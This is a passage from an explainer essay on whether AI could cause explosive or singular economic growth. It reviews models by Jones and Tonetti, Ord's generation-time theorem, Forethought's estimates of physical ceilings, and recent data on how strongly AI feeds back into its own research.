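These gains look small partly because the calculation assumes that workers replaced by AI do no other work. If cognitive workers made up half the workforce and could do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, moving them there would double the supply of labour for that work. At an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would then rise from 19% to about 48%. The actual gain probably lies between these figures, because retraining would take time and many of these workers would be worse at the remaining jobs than the people already doing them. Over a longer period, higher output would also pay for more machines.

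### Two futures from one model

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to project future growth. Automation raises output, and part of that output goes to research. The resulting ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more. They consider two rates of machine progress. The first continues the past pattern in private business. The second, which the newer slides call "Moore's Law everywhere", assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

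If past trends continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 3% late in this century. According to the slides, income per person in 2060 is 15% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. In the paper's March version, whether AI will eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if AI takes over the last human tasks, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, if 3% of tasks stay human forever.

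With Moore's Law everywhere, growth reaches 7.3% a year in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income is 3.2 times the old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times the trend by 2050. In the March version, growth is somewhat slower, but income still becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones sums this up by saying growth could explode, "but slowly". The dates are early even on the model's own assumptions, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual trend.

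A single number, $\Phi$, separates the two futures. It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + p/(1-\omega)}{3\%}$$

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. The term $p/(1-\omega)$ is the same as the one in the reply by Davidson and colleagues, because both come from concentrating human labour on fewer tasks.

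The fuller calculation in the March version puts $\Phi$ at 0.95 if past trends continue and at 2.06 if Moore's Law applied everywhere. At 0.95, with the population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but so gradually that people alive today would see little of the acceleration. At 2.06, the one-variable growth equation predicts infinite income after 23 years. The simulation takes closer to 40 because it includes weak links that hold the feedback back at first, whereas the equation applies the feedback at full strength from the start.

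### Does the assumed pace decide the answer?

At an elasticity of 0.3, $\Phi$ crosses one when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year. The estimate from ChatGPT is 1.7%. The gap is well within the error of such a measurement, yet it determines whether growth settles at a steady rate or explodes. The paper's January version put the baseline economy above the threshold, and the March version puts it just below, although both predict a slow start.

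Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives the elasticity in a later version as 0.2 and the pace of automation as about 2% a year. If the other values have not changed, $\Phi$ is almost exactly one. Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 instead of 13%, because robots should match ordinary workers at general physical labour around 2030. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the scarce input. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many different tasks had much effect on production, so they would not yet show the change.

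Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will be better at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the rest do not matter. The second point is a good one, because kindergartens can remain human without slowing chip production, although they would take up a growing share of measured GDP as everything else became cheap. The first point, a forecast about robots, has less support because it extends a trend from computer-based tasks to physical ones. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

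Coey (2026), in *Why economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model as well as its speed. Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas, which raises productivity on every task according to a fixed pattern, so firms cannot aim research at the bottlenecks and progress in AI cannot outpace progress in general. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow through their own investment. Adding them would directly relieve the scarcity of human labour. Finally, the model assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, so a machine cannot make a person better at a task, whereas many people now use AI to do their own work faster.

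Most of these changes would speed up growth, but none removes the need to automate the last tasks. They affect how soon the weak links disappear. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. I trust the simulation more as an estimate of what continued automation at the old pace would do than as a forecast for AI.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress. Two people can expect the same AI systems in 2035 and still disagree about whether a shortage of electricians would hold back the rest of the economy.

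### Physical work and instructions

The economist Jakub Growiec and co-authors locate the scarcity differently, dividing inputs into hardware and software. Hardware includes all physical machinery and human physical labour, while software includes the instructions that direct physical action, whether they come from a human mind or a computer program. The two are complements, just as cooking a meal takes both a kitchen and a recipe.

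These definitions are much broader than the ones in $C = K_H \times S$, where doubling software always doubles AI labour, however few chips there are. In Growiec's framework, each doubling of the supply of instructions has a smaller effect than the last unless the machinery that carries them out grows too.

The two descriptions can both be right because they apply to different stages. Chips and algorithms multiply to produce thinking, which must then direct physical work to produce goods. Growiec counts chips as physical equipment, but output depends mostly on the far larger stock of factories, vehicles, power plants and human manual labor.

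For a numerical case, let $P$ be physical work and $M$ the supply of instructions, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5:

$$Y = \frac{2PM}{P+M}$$

If $P = M = 1$ at the start, a tenfold rise in $M$ raises output by 82%, and an infinite rise only doubles it. Physical machinery can accumulate, however, which raises this limit. If robots can do all the physical work, output eventually becomes proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy behaves like $Y = AK$ with a higher $A$. If the economy starts with three units of machinery per unit of output, saves 20% of output and loses 5% of its machines a year, its stock of machines grows by 1.7% a year. Unlimited thinking would double the output per machine and raise that growth rate to 8.3%.

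An explosion in AI labour would therefore lead to fast but steady growth, at a rate set by how quickly machines can build more machines. Growth would accelerate only if AI also kept improving the machines, for example by designing robots that need less material. If people still had to do some of the physical work, the steady growth would end, because human physical labour would become the scarce input.

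### A hyperbolic input and a slow one

In a note, Houlden, who co-wrote the network paper with Davidson and colleagues, asks more generally whether output also reaches a singularity when it is produced by combining an input that grows hyperbolically with one that grows slowly.

Let the fast input be $X = 10/(10-t)$, which starts at one and reaches infinity after ten years. The slow input stays at one, and the two have equal weights. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution:

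| Elasticity | Output in year 5 | Output in year 9 | Output in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | Infinite |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | Infinite |

If the elasticity is one or more, output reaches infinity on the same date as the fast input, even though the slow input has half the weight and does not grow. If the elasticity is below one, output stays finite, and from year 10 it can grow only as fast as the slow input.

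The approach to that limit can look very different, however, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, output growth rises gently from 5% to 10% a year and then stops. At 0.8, output grows sixfold in the final year, and its growth rate rises without limit just before the end. In year 9, it would be hard to tell this economy from one with an elasticity of one by measuring output. Testing whether AI's effect is fading would require measuring AI's share of spending, which falls throughout in the first two rows and stays constant or rises in the others.

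The fast input here grows independently of output, as software might on a fixed stock of chips. If the fast input depends on output, as chips do, the limit on output also removes the singularity in the input. Firms buy chips out of finite output, so the stock of chips cannot become infinite in finite time unless chip quality does.

### AI that improves at research and AI that improves at everything

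The product $C = K_H \times S$ represents AI labour as a single quantity that every sector can use. Real systems may improve much faster at some tasks than at others. An AI trained to write code and run machine-learning experiments could get far better at AI research without learning to repair a pump or persuade a customer.

In the equations, such narrow progress raises AI labour in software research and takes $f_S$ towards 100%, while the automated share of goods production, $f_Y$, barely rises. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in goods production. With an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5, even infinite AI labour on those tasks would raise effective labour by only 8% to 11%. Output would hardly grow, and so would provide little more money for chips. Any explosion in software would have to come from the software loop alone, with little extra computing for experiments.

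With broad progress, each improvement also lets AI do new kinds of work, so $f_Y$ rises along with AI labour, as the inequality of Davidson and colleagues requires. At an elasticity of 0.5 and an $f_Y$ of 5%, effective labour cannot exceed 1.11 times the workforce, however much AI labour grows. Raising $f_Y$ to 90% lifts that limit to 100 times the workforce.

The boundary between the two also matters within research. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that ran experiments perfectly but could not choose them would leave $f_S$ below 100%. Choosing experiments would then become the weak link in software research, and with an elasticity below one, it would eventually stop the acceleration there too.

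Narrow AI could also help create broad AI. Many AI researchers could work on robot control, on learning from fewer examples or on simulators for physical tasks. Bayesian Investor thinks that general learning methods for robots already exist, and that robots mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering. If so, success in AI research would soon spread to goods production. But if each occupation needs its own data from real workplaces, AI researchers could improve the learning methods quickly and still have to wait for the data. The number of researchers would then grow much faster than the share of tasks AI can do, and the inequality would fail even though AI research was fully automated.

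## Whether the blow-up survives when each round takes time

In the equations so far, every new chip or algorithm contributes to research immediately. But a laboratory has to train a new model, and a factory has to make a new chip, before that model or chip can help design the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass through a feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

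Ord compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well, but a step in AI research can last months or years.

### Rounds of fixed length

The continuous equation $dA/dt = A^2$ has a singularity. If the feedback comes in separate rounds, the corresponding rule is

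$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Once $A$ is large, each round roughly squares it, which roughly doubles its number of digits, so growth is double-exponential. But if a round takes a year, $A$ is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if each round adds $e^{A_n}$ instead of $A_n^2$, which produces a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every year.

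The next table shows the level of $A$ relative to its starting value, if growth starts at 10% a year in both cases.

| | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous feedback | 2.0 | 10 | Infinite | | |
| One round a year | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 16,000 | 70 trillion |

A fixed delay has the same effect if growth is continuous but depends on the level of AI some time ago:

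$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

During the first $T$ years, the right-hand side depends only on levels that AI reached before the start, so it is finite, and $A$ is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to every later period of $T$ years.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar model to derive a limit on how fast gains in AI capability can amplify themselves. The model's reproduction number $\mathcal{R}$ compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder, and a small gain in capability amplifies itself if $\mathcal{R}$ exceeds one. With a fixed delay $\tau$, the rate of amplification cannot exceed $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$, however much research effort a laboratory adds. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and the delay is half a year, a gain can at most double every half-year.

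Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the sequence above, the fifth round multiplies $A$ by 1,807, which is almost 11 doublings. If each round takes a year, the average doubling time in the fifth round is about five weeks, and in later rounds it falls towards zero. Someone who saw only the doubling times might expect a singularity, although every round takes a year.

### Ord's theorem

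Let $T_n$ be the time that round $n$ takes and $\Delta A_n$ the gain from it. Ord's theorem is that $A$ has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The proof has three cases. If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ stays bounded even after infinitely many rounds. If the round times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and $A$ passes every finite level within it.

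Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose round $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. The gains are enormous, but the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Now suppose round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. The round times add up to 100.6 years and the gains to infinity, so there is a singularity. Yet $A$ reaches only about 500 in the first century, then passes every finite level in the next seven months. For most of that century, $A$ is far larger on the path without a singularity, so almost anyone would find that path more alarming.

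Super-exponential growth without a singularity is also possible in continuous time, as in the earlier equation $dA/dt = A \log A$. Ord suggests that this might arise if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rises with $\log A$ because ideas spread weakly between them, making total progress proportional to $A \log A$. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. However, replacing $\log A$ with even $(\log A)^{1.01}$ produces a singularity in continuous time. With a lower limit on the generation time, growth is super-exponential without a singularity whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to $A$.

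### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose rounds do get shorter. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he considered the future of self-improving AI, and Ord uses his model as an example. Suppose AI does all the research that keeps computers improving, and a fixed amount of research time doubles their speed. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next one. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and infinitely many fit into

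$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing difficulty of research, but including it has only a modest effect. With the $\beta$ of 0.2 from the Moore's Law data, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and all the doublings together take 4.7 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. If the $n$th generation of machines is $n^2$ times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take 1.64 times as long as the first. If it is only $n$ times as fast, the total time is infinite.

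A lower limit on the round time prevents the blow-up. Suppose that making a new generation of chips always takes at least three months. The first four doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Speed then grows 16-fold every year, whereas without the limit it would become infinite after four years. Ten years after the start, computers are about 500 million times faster.

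### How long the rounds take now

The software loop needs a new or improved model, while the hardware loops need new chips and places to run them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough times for many of these steps, and Ord adds the shortest and longest times.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Improving a scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools | Seconds |
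| Fine-tuning a trained model | Days to months |
| Training a frontier model from scratch | About 3 months |
| Fitting new technology into chip factories and making a stock of chips | Many months |
| Building a chip factory | Years |
| Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chips | Decades |

Chip design falls in the middle of this range. For example, OpenAI and Broadcom developed the Jalapeño chip in nine months. New data centres also need power, cooling and networking, and Burtsev points out that these expand at the pace of physical construction.

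Which of these times matters depends on which loops a singularity requires. Under the continuous condition for two stocks, software can explode on a fixed stock of chips if $br$ is above one, where $b$ is AI's exponent in software research. Slow factories then cannot prevent a singularity, and only the time needed to produce better software can. If $br$ is below one, a singularity requires a growing stock of chips. Any fixed delay between earning the money for a chip and switching it on then rules out a singularity, even if software improves instantly, because the stock of chips is finite during each delay and software therefore stays finite too.

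The earlier example in which $a$ was 0.1 and $b$ was 0.95 is of this second kind. Its singularity in year 117 depends on firms buying chips faster and faster, with no minimum delivery time. Whether $r$ for software is slightly above or slightly below one, which is disputed, therefore determines whether the shortest possible round is a training run or a chip order. The continuous condition does not show this difference.

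### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closest to answering Ord, though it appeared more than a year before his paper. This research note, which Forethought describes as rough, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. A laboratory can use better training algorithms to train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in less time.

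Forethought estimates that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the one before instead of 87%. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 9.2 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7, so the singularity comes about 20% later.

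The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, because laboratories have had no reason to shorten their training runs in advance. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, software initially doubles about once a month and laboratories use half their computing for continual retraining. If three doublings of software are enough to double the pace, a singularity comes after 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it comes after 16 months if the first training run took 100 days, and after 10 months if it took 30.

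These calculations satisfy Ord's theorem because they let training time fall without limit. They assume that a laboratory can always finish sooner by spreading the remaining work over more chips, and Forethought concedes that retraining could slow progress much more if this is wrong. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, which seems the safer assumption because training consists of many small updates, each starting from the result of the last. The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Forethought's covers the period when training time can still fall and Ord's covers what follows.

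Some improvements need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools or running the same model more cheaply. Forethought thinks these could allow a very fast explosion. Ord doubts that such improvements could sustain one, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may improve for a while, but its underlying model stays the same.

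A better AI also doesn't automatically shorten the next round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, distinguishes improving an AI system from improving the process that produces further improvements. A laboratory could build better and better models with the same training procedure, but the time needed to produce the next one would not fall.

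### How short could the hardware rounds get?

Forethought argues that the slowest steps need not determine how fast the hardware loops run. Laboratories would automate the fastest steps first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the slower ones. For example, AI could find quicker ways to build chip factories. Many slow steps also contribute little to progress. Basic materials science can take decades to affect chips, but it matters less than chip design and better manufacturing equipment.

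Forethought estimates how far this could go by looking at how quickly fruit flies can double their combined computing power. Fruit flies grow from egg to adult in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, so the number of fly brains would double roughly once a day. Forethought concludes that a doubling time of about a day is conceivable for AI too, which would be about 100 times as fast as recent progress in effective compute.

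The comparison with flies suggests that no law of nature forbids such a pace, but it provides little evidence about chip factories. Forethought notes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software. A fly also grows from food that is already there, whereas a chip factory needs machines from hundreds of other factories. Even if a chip factory could double its output in a day, a day is still a positive generation time, which would rule out a singularity.

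Power could also limit progress. In Burtsev's illustration, far more capable AI needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and physical capacity grows by about 25% a year. The software advances needed to move from one to the other would take about 12 years. If the world starts with eight times the capacity that human-level AI needs, the infrastructure is ready after about 10 years and causes no delay. If it starts with only twice that capacity, the infrastructure takes about 16 years and delays the move.

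Burtsev chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, and the 25% growth rate is far below the recent rate. If AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take just over three years instead of 16. Whether power becomes the bottleneck therefore depends mostly on how long that pace can last.

### Physical ceilings

A minimum generation time limits how fast AI can grow, while a ceiling limits how far. Forethought estimated the room for improvement in each loop, in factors of ten:

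| Loop | Room for improvement | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 factors of ten | The most efficient way to learn |
| Chip technology | About 6 | The energy needed to erase information |
| Chip production | About 5, or 14 using all the Sun's energy | The energy available |

The software figure has two parts. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10²⁹ operations, while a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed by five factors of ten. The other seven are a very uncertain guess at how much more efficient than the brain software could become.

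The limit for chips has a firmer basis. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at

$$E_{\min} = k_B\, \mathcal{T} \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\mathcal{T}$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt can pay for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. Forethought thinks the current kind of chip could improve by only about two of the six factors of ten. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

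Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, convert a data centre's limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth into an upper bound on how fast capability can improve. To test for a singularity, they assume growth at that maximum speed and apply the same integral test as Ord.

In the model of chips and software, AI labour could still become infinite under a power limit if software could improve without bound. AI labour is the number of operations a second multiplied by the useful work software gets from each one, and a power limit caps only the first. Ruling out infinite AI labour also requires a ceiling on software efficiency, which is the least certain of the estimates above.

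In the very long run, distance also limits growth. Once people or machines had used all the energy of the Sun, they would have to expand to other stars to keep growing. Ord notes that such growth is at most cubic, which is slower than any exponential, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled.

Ord also warns that an explosion could stop far below all these limits. The best possible neural network might be much less capable than some other design, and some skills might need training data that nobody has. The chosen measure of AI may also have no ceiling. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only reached 100%. A singularity in such a measure is physically possible but would not make the AI infinitely intelligent.

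### Enormous growth without a singularity

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could have four phases:

1. Human researchers sustain exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and rounds get shorter, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows.

In this sequence, each round improves AI by the same percentage. If the percentage instead rises from round to round, growth can stay super-exponential after the generation time stops falling.

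Combining the minimum time per round with Forethought's ceiling for software shows how much the minimum matters. The ceiling is twelve factors of ten, or about 40 doublings. Suppose each round doubles the efficiency of software, the first round takes a year, and the time per round halves after every five rounds until it reaches the minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Time to complete 40 doublings |
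|---|---|
| No minimum | 7.7 years |
| One week | 7.8 years |
| One month | 8.9 years |
| Three months | 13 years |
| Six months | 21 years |
| One year (rounds never get shorter) | 40 years |

Only the path in the top row leads to a singularity, but a minimum of one week would delay software's arrival at the ceiling by only about five weeks. A minimum of one month would delay it by just over a year. The minimum starts to make a large practical difference at around three months, which is about how long a frontier training run takes. Whether laboratories can cut that time to a few weeks therefore matters far more for the next decade than whether they could ever cut it to zero.

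Burtsev's simulations use a fixed delay of half a year and a ceiling on capability, which rules out a singularity. AI takes 72 years to go from human-level to far above it without feedback, but less than half a year with the strongest feedback. Burtsev had no data to estimate the strength of the feedback, so the result shows only that a very sudden change is possible with a fixed delay.

Ord stresses that the absence of a singularity would not make AI progress manageable. If AI merely made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Forethought estimates a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

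Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it, to help show which path AI is on. But even accurate reports could not confirm that a singularity was coming, because a fall in generation times from a year to a month would fit both a path to zero and one that levels off at three weeks.

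## What current data say about the strength of the feedback

AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, so the software loop is running. It can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI leads to a further one at least as large. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the further improvement is only a little over half as large. Their estimate covers only the software loop. Evidence about the hardware loops has to come from company budgets and national statistics.

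### Nine percent a point, against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed constant. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7.

If returns to research, $r$, are one, the feedback loop just sustains itself when each point that models gain makes research about 15% more productive. Models have gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. Making algorithms 1% more efficient therefore adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15.4% more productive, this gain makes research 1% more productive, which eventually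 improves algorithms by another 1%.

The estimate uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its baseline. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code, and studies from that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

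The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the gain. The first two rows use the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Further improvement after a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14% |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56% |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1% |

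Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they use. More importantly, it covers only people's own work, while research also needs computing for experiments. If labour's exponent in research is one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point of the score.

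A second method, based on spending, also points to a low figure. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the share of research spending that goes to running AI models equals the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour. An older study of the trade-off between better models and more computing time implies that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. The feedback would reach the threshold only if running AI models took up half of all research spending at the 30% estimate, or all of it at 15%. Laboratories don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

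But the threshold is uncertain because it depends on $r$. The tenfold estimate of yearly software progress would put $r$ at 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9%. The 2.5-fold estimate for the first stage of training at frontier scale would raise it to 18%. The comparison gives a rough idea of the distance to the threshold, but the gap between 9% and 15% is well within the error of the inputs.

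### Why the figure is probably rising

The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to raise productivity more than earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the early models could do almost no useful research. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by 20% in total, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 15% a point, for the whole gain to be fourfold. The loop could then already be at the threshold, even though the average is far below it.

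Other signs suggest that AI's contribution is growing. OpenAI has increased the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding 100-fold, which suggests that the company finds AI labour much more useful than before. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

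AI laboratories hold most of the data needed to settle how strong the feedback is. Estimates of algorithmic progress are weak after 2024 because companies stopped disclosing how much computing they use for training. Outsiders also don't know how research spending divides among staff, experiments, data and running AI models, or what share of technical advances came from AI. The most useful study still missing is a randomised trial that gives some researchers a better model than others and measures how much more they achieve. Existing studies mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't, which does not show how much more researchers achieve with each additional index point. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form.

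### The loop that the calibration leaves out

The calibration holds the stock of chips constant, which leaves out the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues do this for simplicity and because they expect that loop to be slower. The omission is large because two loops that each fall short can be strong enough together. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56%, so the loops through hardware would have to supply the remaining 0.44%. Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, with returns to chip research of 5, they could do so if AI did about 9% of chip research. If the productivity gain was only twofold, AI would have to do about 14%.

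A figure below 15% is therefore evidence against a singularity on a fixed stock of chips, but not against one in an economy that keeps buying more. To test the larger condition, Cunningham and colleagues would need five more estimates, including how much output rises when AI models improve, on which they found little direct evidence. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

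### Chips, algorithms and staff

All the inputs to AI progress are growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect these estimates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Installed AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold |
| Computing used to train a leading model | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, first stage of training | 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages | 3.5- to 10-fold |
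| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2- to 3-fold |
| Revenue of AI laboratories | About 3-fold, faster at Anthropic |

The rates for algorithms and chips may not be independent. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up, so progress would eventually stop if the stock of chips were fixed. But they suggest that researchers developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

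Growth of 3.3-fold a year in chips and threefold a year in algorithms does not establish that the two feedback loops are operating, because a model with no feedback can produce the same numbers. Even if AI did no research and earned no revenue, investors could make the hardware stock grow 3.3-fold a year by raising their spending 2.5-fold a year, since the price of computing has halved about every 2.5 years. If laboratories used this money to triple their staff and experimental computing each year, software would also grow threefold a year at an $r$ of one. In this example $a$ and $b$, AI's exponents in goods production and software research, are both zero, and growth would end soon after the investors stopped raising their spending.

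Cunningham and colleagues note that investment finances much more of the laboratories' spending than revenue does. The companies that build data centres are also spending ahead of their returns. According to Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. These firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion. Wachter and Wachter infer from this spending that the firms expect the AI sector's productivity to rise about 2.7-fold. The spending is therefore evidence of what investors believe about the economic loop, but not of whether those beliefs are correct.

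Investors' money can still form part of a loop if investors contribute more whenever AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a laboratory's whole budget as its output and measuring how much a better model adds to that budget through sales or fundraising. Such a loop could run for years before it depended on revenue. It could also break suddenly, because investors can change their minds much faster than customers can change how they work. Revenue that triples every year is better evidence of a closed loop, but investors also funded the models that generated that revenue.

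### Nordhaus's tests

If the economic loop were closing, the effects should eventually appear in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven tests for this and applied them to American data. He counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

The tests come from a model in which the productivity of information capital (computers and software) rises at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and labour is above one, firms use more and more of it, and growth keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity growth of 10% a year, economic growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years. This is a Type I explosion in the terms of Aghion and colleagues, because growth stays finite at every date.

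The last column of the table shows later results from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators that the lab updates monthly.

| Measure | Expected change near a singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on goods that get cheaper fast | Rises | Slight fall | Not included |
| Productivity growth | Rises | No rise from 1.3% a year | No break from recent levels |
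| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Still rising |
| Price of capital relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fall slowed from 1.5% to 0.5% a year | Not included |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises fast | Slow fall | Dropped |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software up from 0.7% to 1.6% since 1990 | Still rising |
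| Wage growth | Rises | Slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year | Not included |

Only two of the seven tests were positive. Nordhaus extended those two trends in a straight line and found that growth would not reach 20% for about a century or more. He concluded that the singularity was not near. He reached the same conclusion in the published 2021 version, which used a slightly different list of tests.

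Linear extrapolation predicts an accelerating process poorly, so the tests are more informative about current conditions than about when a singularity would occur. Most of them also respond late, because AI could speed up AI research enormously before it changed a country's wages or capital stock. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips might not appear in these statistics until it was well under way.

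Nordhaus's model is also limited by its reliance on capital easily replacing labour. *Data-Driven Automation* reaches infinite output in finite time without that assumption. In its model, data and capital each speed up the accumulation of the other, although either alone would produce only finite growth. Evidence of a low elasticity of substitution would therefore count against Nordhaus's route to a singularity, but not against every route.

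### What later data show

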